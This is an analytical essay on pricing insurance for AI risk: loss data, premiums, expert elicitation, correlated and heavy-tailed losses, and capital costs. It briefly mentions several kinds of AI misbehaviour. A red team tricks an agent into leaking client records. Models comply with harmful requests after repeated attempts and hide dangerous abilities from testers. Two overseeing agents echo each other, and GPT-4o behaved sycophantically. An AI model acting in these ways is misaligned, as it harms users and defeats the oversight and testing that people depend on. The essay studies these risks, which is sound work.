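Losses from AI vary so widely that their average would be a poor guide to the next one. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. There is also little data. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants about AI in 2025, it noted that most answers were based on opinion.

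Treating generative AI as one risk hides large differences, though. Leung and colleagues reduce Berliner's list to six criteria and apply them to individual threats. False output from a chatbot meets all six. Each error is more or less random, separate customers suffer separate errors, and a contract can cap the cost.

The failure of a model on which thousands of businesses rely still counts as random, but it fails three other criteria for insurability, because the losses aren't independent, their total has no clear maximum, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from such a failure. It is the only systemic threat in their catalogue, so the study provides little evidence about bioterrorism or loss of control.

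In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. That may be enough to support a market in cover for chatbot errors, but insurers would want far more to cover a catastrophe.

### A price for catastrophic cover

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. The reports don't give the premium. The company was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

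Anthropic's registration statement suggests that the shortage persists. The company warns that a catastrophe could exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity, and that it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" in a passage quoted by National Law Review. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have a legal reason to list risks thoroughly, because investors can sue over one they failed to mention. Still, Anthropic is a buyer in this market, and its account agrees with what insurers and brokers say.

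The closest thing to a public price for catastrophic cover is an estimate in Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, based on his conversations with insurers. The paper considers a law requiring frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, including biological weapons attacks and critical infrastructure failures. If the required limit were no more than a few hundred million dollars, Trout thinks a few large insurers might offer cover for about 6–10% of the limit per year. At limits much above $500 million, he expects too few insurers to take part for the market to work.

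At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30–50 million a year. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, although very large and complex accounts occasionally pay ten times as much. Insurance for faulty technology services usually costs 0.3–3%. The catastrophic rate is therefore at least 12 times the usual cyber rate, but not much higher than the rate for the most difficult cyber accounts.

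This price doesn't translate directly into a probability, because part of the premium is loading rather than expected loss, and not every claim uses up the full limit. Without those two complications, a 10% rate would mean a total loss every 10 years, and a 6% rate one about every 17 years. If only half of the premium were expected loss, the range would be 20 to 33 years, and if only a tenth were, it would be 100 to 167 years. Insurers may want a large loading for this kind of risk, since they need capital for a disaster even if they think it's unlikely.

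Smaller claims also make it harder to infer catastrophic risk from a policy's price. Suppose a $500 million policy costs $40 million a year, and half of that is expected loss. The insurer might expect a $500 million claim every 25 years, or a $100 million claim every five years and nothing larger.

An insurer that would accept a premium of 10% of the limit presumably expects to pay out less than that, so it must put the chance of a full claim below 1 in 10 per year, which rules out very little. The quoted range also comes from informal conversations about a hypothetical law, and no insurer has to honour it. Because it is a single range for the whole industry, it can't show whether one developer is more dangerous than another.

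### What can we learn from a refusal?

An insurer may refuse to quote because it believes a disaster is likely, has no idea how likely one is, lacks the capital to pay for one, or already carries too much AI risk in its other policies. Anthropic's filing mentions "capacity or expertise" as possible obstacles, and an insurer could lack both even if the risk were small. Trout adds that insurability depends heavily on an insurer's appetite for risk. Insurers can learn about an ordinary new risk by selling small policies and studying the claims, but the first claim from a new catastrophic risk could ruin them, so they typically leave that market.

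Insurers would often refuse cover whether the risk of disaster was high or low, so a refusal should change our estimate of that risk very little. Suppose an insurer would refuse 95% of the time if the annual chance of disaster were 1 in 100, and 90% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability of the more dangerous one from 50% to about 51% after a refusal.

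In the 1990s, stories about the millennium bug were widespread, and Trout describes how insurers took extensive steps to exclude losses from it. The disaster never came, but insurers had also pressed policyholders to fix their systems, which may have helped. Even in hindsight, we can't easily tell whether the exclusions reflected a serious danger or just a well-publicised one.

Refusing one developer and accepting another would be much more informative. Suppose insurers examine both Alder and Birch, then cover only Alder. Their capital and their general ignorance about AI are the same in both cases, so the refusal probably has something to do with Birch. If they would refuse a dangerous developer 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a refusal should raise a prior 50% probability that Birch is dangerous to about 86%. The refusal would be even more useful if the insurers said which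 safeguard would change their minds. But insurers and brokers rarely publish individual refusals, and Birch has good reason not to disclose its own.

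## Setting a premium without a loss history

An insurer that agrees to cover Birch has to set a premium. For ordinary risks, it starts from past claims. Suppose a car insurer covered 100,000 similar cars last year and paid 5,000 claims averaging $4,000. That is 0.05 claims per car, so the expected loss is $200 per car. An actuary (a specialist in the statistics of insurance) adjusts this figure for changes since then, such as higher repair costs, and for claims that drivers haven't reported yet. The insurer then adds its loading.

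This works because there are so many claims that chance moves the total by only about 3% either way from year to year. Insurers of catastrophic AI risk have no past claims to use.

Actuaries have a method for small samples called credibility theory, which Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, describe as equivalent to Bayes's theorem. The actuary starts with an estimate from elsewhere, the prior, and moves it towards the insurer's own data, moving it further when there are more data. A new car insurer can take its prior from other companies' claims. Nobody has claims from an AI catastrophe, so the prior for that risk has to come from someone's judgment.

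### Twenty years without a catastrophe

Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without causing a catastrophe. If each had a 14% chance of causing one every year, the chance of seeing none in those 20 developer-years would still be about 5%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only annual probabilities above about 14%. If a policy covering one developer would pay its full $100 million limit after a catastrophe, the expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to about $14 million a year.

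A prior narrows this range, but then the price depends mostly on the prior. Suppose one insurer starts out thinking that the annual chance is about 1%, and another thinks it is about 10%. Each describes its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. The first uses Beta(1, 99), which works like a memory of one catastrophe in 100 developer-years. The second uses Beta(1, 9), or one catastrophe in ten. Each year without a catastrophe adds one to the second number, so after 20 of them the estimates are:

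- First insurer: 1 ÷ (1 + 99 + 20) = 1/120, or about 0.8%
- Second insurer: 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 20) = 1/30, or about 3.3%

Both insurers have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly, yet the second insurer's expected loss is four times the first's. It would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe (60 years with five developers) to bring the higher estimate within 30% of the lower one. A catastrophe in the next developer-year would raise the first estimate to about 1.7% and the second to about 6.5%, so the second would still be about four times the first.

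Even this calculation overstates how informative the data are, because it counts every developer-year equally. An underwriter pricing cover for a 2026 model may think that an uneventful 2022 is almost irrelevant. If only the latest year counts, there are five developer-years, and they rule out only annual probabilities above about 45%. Underwriters can also learn from incidents that fall short of a catastrophe, but then they have to judge how often such incidents would turn into one.

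### Claims that go out of date

Insurers will eventually have plenty of claims for ordinary AI losses, but the technology may have changed by then. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete without help has been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend continues and a claim takes two years to arise and settle, then by the time an actuary learns what an agent's error cost, newer agents will be able to handle tasks 64 times as long.

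An insurer that relied on old claims might expect too many losses and underestimate the largest ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimates that publicly known AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, and an insurer that applied the 2023 rate to 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this fall is weak, because the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm. Meanwhile, the costliest incidents seem to be getting worse. In 2022 the best-known case was Air Canada's invented refund policy. By 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had lost it contracts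 worth tens of millions of dollars.

The insured system can also change during the policy period. A company that buys cover in January may switch to a new model in March and let it make payments in June, without any change in its premium.

Researchers who study AI insurance have to use assumptions in place of the missing claims data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its loss sizes from scenarios. It checks them against records of cyber and software losses, but doesn't use those records to estimate how often AI agents fail. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, assumes a multiplier of 2.95 to turn losses into premiums. Its term for extreme losses, 2.56, comes from two further assumptions. Such models can show how a market might behave if the assumptions hold, but they aren't evidence of what a premium should be.

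### Pricing a tax agent

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set premiums using tests and usage data until they have enough claims. Trout's employer sells underwriting services for AI agents, so it would benefit if insurers accepted this approach. Trout and colleagues' pricing formula uses severity, probability, exposure and adjustments. To see where an insurer might get each number, suppose an accountancy firm uses an AI agent to draft 40,000 tax returns a year. All figures in this example are invented.

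The insurer can estimate severity from similar mistakes by people. Suppose an accountant's serious error typically costs $10,000 in penalties and legal fees. The insurer also hires a red team, which attacks the agent to find out how badly it can fail. The team tricks it into sending one client's records to another. The insurer guesses that one error in 100 will involve a leak like this, at an extra cost of $200,000, which raises the average cost of an error to $12,000.

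To estimate the probability of a claim, the insurer runs a performance evaluation, which measures how often the agent fails at its normal work. The insurer gives the agent 10,000 old tax returns with known answers and finds five errors serious enough to cause a claim, or one per 2,000 returns.

The exposure here is the 40,000 returns. If one return in 2,000 has an error, the insurer expects 20 errors and $240,000 in losses a year. Insurers often use revenue or the number of employees as a rough measure of exposure, but Trout and colleagues prefer to measure AI use directly, much as some car insurers record driving. Data from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's partners suggest that use jumps when a company moves from a trial to normal operation, and revenue might not reflect that jump for some time.

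The system factor lowers the premium for good safeguards. Suppose an accountant reviews the largest returns, and the software keeps clients' documents separate from the agent's instructions, so that text hidden in a document can't redirect the agent. The insurer gives a 15% discount, for a factor of 0.85. Trout and colleagues point to discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. For AI agents, the size of the discount is still mostly a guess, because few claims show how much each safeguard helps.

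The insurer sets the sector factor at 1.15, since tax errors can attract regulators, and the accumulation factor at 1.2, in case a fault in the underlying model affects many firms at once. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is:

$240,000 × 0.85 × 1.15 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $313,000

The sector factor may count some losses twice. The $10,000 estimate came from accountants' errors, so it already includes penalties from tax authorities. An underwriter who applied the formula without noticing this would charge too much.

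A bigger problem is that five errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If a test finds five errors in 10,000 returns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000. With everything else unchanged, the premium could then be anywhere from about $100,000 to $730,000. The insurer can narrow this range by running more tests. If it finds 50 errors in 100,000 returns, the range is about $230,000 to $410,000. I think the best argument for using tests is that they let an insurer collect more data without waiting for claims.

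Trout and colleagues stress two other advantages of tests. Tests measure the particular agent being insured, whereas industry-wide claims would average it with better and worse agents, even if they all used the same model. Tests also measure the agent as it is now, so an insurer can repeat them after every major change.

### Where tests fall short

Running more tests reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if the tests are unrealistic. The accountancy firm's old returns may be tidy, while new clients send blurred receipts and contradict themselves. If the agent makes twice as many errors with real clients, the premium should be about $626,000. Testing it on another 100,000 tidy returns would make the insurer more confident in the wrong price. Trout and colleagues warn that a model which refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth attempt, so a test with one question per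 conversation would miss the failure.

A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that even open-ended testing can't fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals what it can do. This is probably a minor concern for a tax agent but a serious one for a frontier developer's policy, because an insurer could give the developer a discount for a model that hid dangerous abilities from testers. How much an insurer can find out also depends on how much access the developer allows.

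Even a realistic test doesn't measure how much money an insurer should expect to lose. Suppose one model refuses 99% of dangerous questions about biology and another refuses 98%. The second fails twice as often, but its expected loss might be almost the same if the answers are useless to anyone without laboratory training, or much higher if the extra failures include the one step that a terrorist couldn't work out alone.

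Property insurers set prices using scores from the Insurance Services Office, which rates US communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire protection, including fire engines, water supply and emergency communications. The system descends from one introduced in 1915, so insurers have had about a century of fires to learn how the scores relate to losses. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents. Insurers could learn fairly quickly how to use it to price the risk of tax errors, but they would have no catastrophic losses to compare it with.

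Rare failures are hard to measure, let alone price. Suppose a model never gives dangerous help in a million test conversations. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. If users had a billion such conversations a year, that would allow up to 3,000 failures. The chance that one of these failures leads to a disaster depends on who is asking, what else they know, and whether the police catch them first, none of which is measured by testing the model.

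### Asking experts about disasters

One way to estimate those other probabilities is expert elicitation, a structured method of asking specialists for numbers. A risk model built on elicitation typically divides a disaster into steps. Suppose experts estimate a 10% chance per year that a capable group attempts an attack with a model's help, a 20% chance that the model's safeguards fail, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 annual probability of a successful attack.

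Splitting the problem up makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the errors in the estimates multiply. The true probability would be about 1 in 37 if every estimate were three times too low, and 1 in 27,000 if every estimate were three times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who share a view of how models fail may well be wrong in the same direction at every step.

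An even harder problem is that experts may not have thought of the disaster at all. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. "Dark speculation" is their proposal for moving disasters from the last group into the second:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster. It could be an insurer, a charity or part of the government.
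2. Underwriters estimate how often such a disaster would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates and publishes them with the story.
5. The agency writes a new story, and the process starts again.

In one story, a terrorist designs a nerve agent with a model's help, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. The story includes specific times, places and people, so underwriters can estimate injuries and costs. It also shows the points at which somebody could have stopped the attack.

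The agency calculates a version of expected loss by multiplying each kind of disaster's estimated frequency by its average cost and adding up the results. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices each imagined disaster only with probability π. For each disaster, that analyst leaves out (1 − π) × frequency × cost on average. If underwriters estimate that a disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $10 billion, its expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it would leave out $40 million of that on average.

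This calculation measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, not against the truth. The paper allows for mistakes in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero, which a mistake shared by all the underwriters wouldn't do. It also considers that frightened underwriters may exaggerate a disaster, in which case the analyst who never thought of it may come closer to the truth. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues want some people to write the stories and others to price them, so that underwriters can judge a gripping story sceptically.

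They acknowledge other weaknesses. Writers may keep inventing disasters like those they already know. The basic model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack may inspire others. Publishing the stories could help terrorists, and a misaligned AI system might choose a method nobody had described, so some stories may have to stay secret.

*Dark Speculation* reports no trial of the method and concludes that the best way to learn whether it is useful is to use it. The nearest thing to a trial may be the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey, which asked insurers, nearly all of them underwriters, to rate ordinary AI losses. The association wrote 65 scenarios but got enough answers to analyse only four, with between six and 19 responses each. For one scenario, an AI malfunction that shuts down a company's computer systems, more than a third of respondents thought the loss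 might be about 15% of a typical policy's limit, while a quarter thought it might use up the whole limit.

That is nearly a sevenfold difference in the cost of a fairly ordinary accident. Many respondents found the questions difficult because they had so little data and didn't know how their customers used AI. But the scenarios were only a sentence long, so people may have imagined different accidents. The association suggests that detailed case studies with specific policy wordings might reveal more, which lends some support to the long stories in *Dark Speculation*.

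### The terrorism exercise

The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much they would lose. One scenario was a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, for which the Treasury specified the street corner and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies where the plane hits and how soon the cloud service recovers.

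Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a version of the terrorism insurance exercise for AI catastrophes. All but small insurers have had to take part in the terrorism exercise since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Estimates suggest that more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with the 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

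One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a car bomb and spread around the world. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers can use what they know about other disasters, because AI would often cause familiar kinds of damage. A hospital that loses power for a week faces about the same costs whether a person or an AI agent attacked the grid. I find this convincing for estimating severity.

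The terrorism exercise doesn't help much with probability, because it asks insurers to assume that the attack has happened and estimate the losses. If they put the losses from an AI attack at $20 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 and $200 million at 1 in 100. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but underwriters can do that only if someone also asks them how likely each disaster is, a question that *Dark Speculation* includes.

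Insurers also don't stake money on these answers as they do on a premium. An insurer that gives the Treasury a poor estimate of a hypothetical loss usually loses nothing, unless it also uses that estimate in its own business.

### A surcharge for ambiguity

Once an insurer has estimated a risk, it still has to decide how much to add to the premium because the estimate is uncertain. Hogarth and Kunreuther call a probability ambiguous if there are too few data to estimate it or if experts disagree about it. Actuaries at a large insurer told the two researchers that they dealt with ambiguity mainly by making subjective adjustments to their usual formulas.

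Insurers can multiply the expected loss by 1 + α, using a larger α when the estimate is more ambiguous. If the expected loss is $1 million and α is 0.3, the price before other costs is $1.3 million. They can instead add an amount that depends on how widely losses could vary. A third method, which can be combined with the others, is to set the price high enough to keep the chance of running out of reserves below a chosen level. Hogarth and Kunreuther found little or no guidance in the actuarial literature on how large the first two adjustments should be.

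Ambiguity can be a good reason to charge more. Suppose an insurer sells two policies, each with an independent 20% chance of a claim. The chance of two claims is 4%. Now suppose two equally credible experts disagree, and one puts the probability for each policy at 10% while the other says 30%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of two claims rises to 5%, the average of 1% and 9%, so a cautious insurer may want a higher premium.

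This reason disappears if the insurer has only one policy, or if all its policies would have claims at the same time. The chance of a claim is then 20% whether or not the experts agree, so standard economic theory predicts the same price. But actuaries whom Hogarth and Kunreuther asked to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty recommended considerably higher prices for ambiguous risks, even when all the computers would fail together. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) describes earlier experiments in which people pricing insurance disliked ambiguity most when the probability of a loss was low, and disliked it more when they played insurers than when they played customers. Catastrophic AI cover combines low probabilities, a few large policies and very ambiguous estimates, so a large surcharge seems likely.

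Competition gives insurers another reason to add a surcharge. The most optimistic insurer tends to win the business, so the winner has probably underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. The more insurers' estimates vary, the larger the surcharge should be.

The best numerical evidence comes from *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, for which Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) surveyed US insurers. They asked the insurers to price cover for 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with each damaged home costing $100,000. The insurers had advice from two risk-modelling firms. In one version, both firms put the probability of damage at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

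The insurers wanted premiums 25–30% higher on average for the ambiguous risks than for the precise one. They also charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes when the firms disagreed than when both gave the same range. For fire they charged 8.3% less, perhaps because insurers normally have good data on house fires.

Much of the 25–30% may come from how insurers average 0.5% and 2%, rather than from aversion to ambiguity. The precise version used 1%, which is the geometric mean of the two numbers (the square root of their product). Cabantous and colleagues point out in a note that the ordinary average is 1.25%. An insurer that used this average would raise its expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250 a home, an increase of 25%. The 25–30% also comes from answers to a questionnaire, and an insurer that had to compete for customers might charge less.

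The choice of average matters much more when estimates are further apart. If one expert puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 1%. The ordinary average gives the right expected loss if both experts are equally likely to be right, but an underwriter who thinks in terms of "ten times more or ten times less" may settle on 1%, which makes the expected loss about one-fifth as large.

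Suppose Alder allows thorough testing, and experts agree that its annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%. Birch allows very little testing, and the experts' estimates are 0.1% and 10%. An insurer that uses the ordinary average of the estimates will charge Birch about five times as much, even if the two companies are equally safe. This gives Birch a good reason to allow more testing, but much of the gap between the premiums reflects how little the insurer knows about Birch.

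## What correlated and extreme losses do to a premium

An insurer that knew the exact probability of every loss would need no surcharge for ambiguity, but it could still charge very different premiums for the same expected loss. The second premise, that the price moves mainly with expected loss, depends on whether claims arrive one at a time or all at once.

A hypothetical insurer has 100 AI policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. Its expected annual loss is therefore $10 million. It must also be able to pay its 99.5th percentile loss, the amount that its losses have at most a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding in a year. Investors supply the difference between that amount and the expected loss as capital, and they want a return of 8% a year on it. This example ignores expenses and profit.

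If the losses are independent, the insurer will have no more than three claims in 98.2% of years and no more than four in 99.7%. The 99.5th percentile loss is therefore four claims, or $40 million. The insurer needs $30 million of capital, which costs $2.4 million a year, so its premiums must total $12.4 million.

Now suppose that all 100 policyholders use one model, and that claims arise only from a flaw that hits all of them together. Each policyholder still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the expected loss is still $10 million. But once every 100 years, on average, the insurer will owe $1 billion, and it must be able to pay. It needs $990 million of capital, which costs $79.2 million a year, so premiums must total $89.2 million.

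Each policyholder now pays $892,000 instead of $124,000, about seven times as much for the same chance of the same loss. The higher premium is 8.9% of the limit, within the 6–10% range that Trout suggested for catastrophic cover after talking to insurers. Anyone reading that rate as a probability would expect a disaster every 11 years instead of every 100.

### How one fault reaches many policyholders

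Trout and colleagues report that the model providers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of AI deployments. A flaw that one of them introduces can quickly reach every product that uses its model. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A provider can also change the risk for thousands of businesses at once by withdrawing a model they rely on.

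Businesses share other software too. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. A single vulnerability at Salesforce exposed customer data held by every agent on its Agentforce platform. Some weaknesses could affect rival providers at the same time, such as vulnerability to malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. A court ruling that expands liability can also raise the expected claims on many policies without any technical fault.

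Agents can also cause losses by reacting to each other, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

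None of this has yet caused a catastrophic loss. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low, or at least manageable through exclusions and low limits. Providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. CSIS is more pessimistic, arguing that a pool of businesses using the same model amounts to one large customer. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

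Most insurers' customers will use a mixture of models, so CSIS's description fits only the extreme case. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business use at 32% in mid-2025, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. Suppose the 100 policyholders are split in the same way, and each of these three providers has an independent 1% chance per year of a flaw that hits all its customers. The other 23 policyholders fail independently. The 99.5th percentile loss is then $320 million, the cost of a flaw at Anthropic.

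The premium depends on how market share is measured. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which OpenAI received 56% of companies' spending on models. If 56 of the 100 policyholders depended on OpenAI, a flaw in its models would cost $560 million.

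| How the 100 policies fail | Expected loss | 99.5th percentile loss | Total premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | $10 million | $40 million | $12.4 million |
| 32 depend on the largest provider | $10 million | $320 million | $34.8 million |
| 56 depend on the largest provider | $10 million | $560 million | $54 million |
| All together | $10 million | $1 billion | $89.2 million |

Neither market share is exactly the number an insurer needs, because many companies use more than one provider. In the same survey, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models, often alongside OpenAI's. A second provider helps a business during an outage, but it doesn't undo bad advice that the first provider's model gave to customers. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same few providers, so an insurer would have to guess which row of the table applies.

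Reinsurance can't easily solve the problem either. A Californian insurer can exchange some of its earthquake risk for a Florida insurer's hurricane risk, which makes both safer. But two insurers whose customers all use the same AI model would just be exchanging the same risk.

### Heavy tails

The insurer of the 100 policies can lose at most $1 billion. The total harm from AI accidents has no such limit, and it may have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the average. Trout and colleagues think AI losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers make little effort to control the worst cases.

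Suppose every accident costs at least $1 million, and accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. Then 10% of accidents cost more than $10 million, 1% cost more than $100 million, and 0.1% cost more than $1 billion. This is a Pareto distribution, in which:

Probability that a loss exceeds x = ($1 million ÷ x)^α

Here α is 1, and a smaller α would mean a heavier tail. Accidents that cost between $1 million and $10 million contribute about $2.3 million to the average cost of an accident. Those between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as common but ten times as expensive, so they contribute another $2.3 million, as does each further tenfold range. The average is $6.9 million if we count accidents up to $1 billion and $13.8 million if we count them up to $1 trillion. With no maximum, the average is infinite. An actuary's running average of claims might stay steady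 for years and then jump after a single accident.

A policy limit solves this problem for the insurer. With a limit of $10 million, the insurer would pay about $3.3 million per accident on average. But the premium for any such policy doesn't reflect how far the worst losses exceed the limit.

Heavy tails can also stop pooling from working. Imagine two insurers that each cover one risk and can each survive a loss of $100 million. If they agree to share both risks equally, it takes a $200 million loss to ruin them, but now either risk can do it. The result depends on how much rarer the larger loss is:

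- If a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely (α = 2), sharing roughly halves each insurer's chance of ruin.
- If it is half as likely (α = 1), sharing makes almost no difference.
- If it is 71% as likely (α = 0.5), sharing raises the chance of ruin by about 41%.

When n insurers share n risks, the chance of ruin rises by a factor of roughly n^(1 − α). At α = 0.5, a pool of 100 insurers would be about ten times as likely to fail as one insurer alone.

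### The nondiversification trap

Actual losses have some maximum, so sharing them will help if enough insurers take part, but that many may never do so. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) shows that insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when they have enough capital between them to share the risk fully. This can happen when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning an insurer's owners can't lose more than they invested.

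A simplified example shows how insurers can lack the capital to cover a disaster. Suppose 20 insurers each have $100 million of capital. Each covers a different, independent disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion.

| Insurers in the pool | Each insurer's share of one disaster | Disasters needed to ruin the pool | Annual chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1 | 1% |
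| 2 | $500 million | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | $200 million | 1 | 4.9% |
| 10 | $100 million | 2 | 0.4% |
| 20 | $50 million | 3 | 0.1% |

A small pool is worse for insurers than no pool. An insurer's owners lose their whole $100 million whether its share of a disaster is $200 million or $1 billion, so reducing that share doesn't help them until it falls below $100 million. All 20 insurers would be much safer in one large pool, but an insurer that expects only a few others to join is better off staying out. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might be able to get enough insurers to join.

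AI catastrophes are harder to pool than the disasters in this example, because they may not be independent. If twenty policies cover models with the same flaw, that flaw could lead to claims on all twenty at once. To get the benefit of a large pool, insurers would have to combine AI risks with unrelated ones, such as hurricanes and earthquakes.

Customers can also cause a market to fail. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) points out that an insurer may struggle to pay many claims at once. If customers know this, demand can rise with the price when the price is low, and the market can settle in a stable state of failure. One possible reason is that customers may not trust very cheap cover. If the insurer of the 100 policyholders with one shared flaw had only $200 million, it could pay just 20 cents for each dollar it owed, and each policy's expected payment would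 fall from $100,000 a year to $20,000. A premium might therefore be low because the insurer is weak, even if the model is dangerous.

### The price of capital

When the 100 policies all pay out together, the cost of capital makes up $79 million of the $89 million in premiums. In theory, capital needn't be so expensive. *The market for catastrophe risk* begins with a world without market imperfections, in which fairly priced reinsurance doesn't change a company's value. Investors there could spread their money across many unrelated disasters, so they would want little more than the expected loss.

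In practice, investors may doubt an insurer's judgement, and insurers can't always raise money quickly. Lakdawalla and Zanjani observe that the price of passing on catastrophe risk seems high, and that insurers don't share the risk as evenly as economic theory predicts.

How much capital a policy needs also depends on the insurer's other business. Suppose another insurer already holds capital for a hurricane that has a 1% chance per year and would cost $1 billion, and it then adds the 100 AI policies that all fail together. The hurricane and the AI flaw will almost never happen in the same year, so the insurer's 99.5th percentile loss remains $1 billion and it needs no more capital. If it charges the AI customers only for the extra cost of covering them, their premiums total about $9 million. If it divides the cost of capital equally between the hurricane and AI customers, the AI customers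 pay $49 million. An insurer with no other business would have to charge $89 million for the same policies.

Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee predict in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures* that specialist insurers will cover risks that are few or correlated, while insurers with many lines of business will cover large numbers of independent risks. If they are right, insurance against catastrophic AI risk will probably cost close to what a specialist insurer would charge.

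Capital for AI cover may be especially expensive because a serious AI catastrophe could also cause a stock market crash. Since ChatGPT's launch, the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Trout and colleagues. In a crash, an insurer's investments might lose value just as the claims arrived. The investors who supplied its capital would probably be losing money elsewhere too, so they might want a higher return than they would for covering hurricanes.

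The price of capital also changes over time. It rises when a disaster, such as a bad hurricane season, leaves insurers short of capital. If the price rises from 8% to 12%, premiums for the 100 policies that fail together rise from $89 million to $129 million (44%), while premiums for the independent policies rise by only 10%.

The opposite happens after several quiet years, when insurers have plenty of capital and compete for business. Suppose the cost of capital falls from 8% to 5% while the annual chance of the shared flaw doubles to 2%. Total premiums then fall by 23%, from $89 million to $69 million, despite the higher risk.

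Premiums may rise after a disaster because insurers have learned something from it, as well as because capital is scarce. Trout and colleagues report that property insurance premiums rose by 5% after the September 11 attacks. Insurers had less capital and a new idea of what terrorists could do, and the rise alone doesn't show how much each mattered. A rise in earthquake premiums after a hurricane would be clearer evidence of scarce capital, since insurers learn nothing about earthquakes from a hurricane.

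### From a premium back to a probability

To work out the probability of disaster from a premium, an observer has to remove everything else that affects the price. For the 100 policies that fail together, let r be the premium as a share of the limit, k the cost of capital and p the annual probability of the flaw. Then:

r = p + k(1 − p), so p = (r − k) ÷ (1 − k)

With a premium of 8.92% and a cost of capital of 8%, this gives the right answer, 1%. But insurers don't publish the return that they need on a particular policy, so the observer has to guess it:

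| Observer's guess at the cost of capital | Estimated annual probability |
|---|---|
| 6% | 3.1% |
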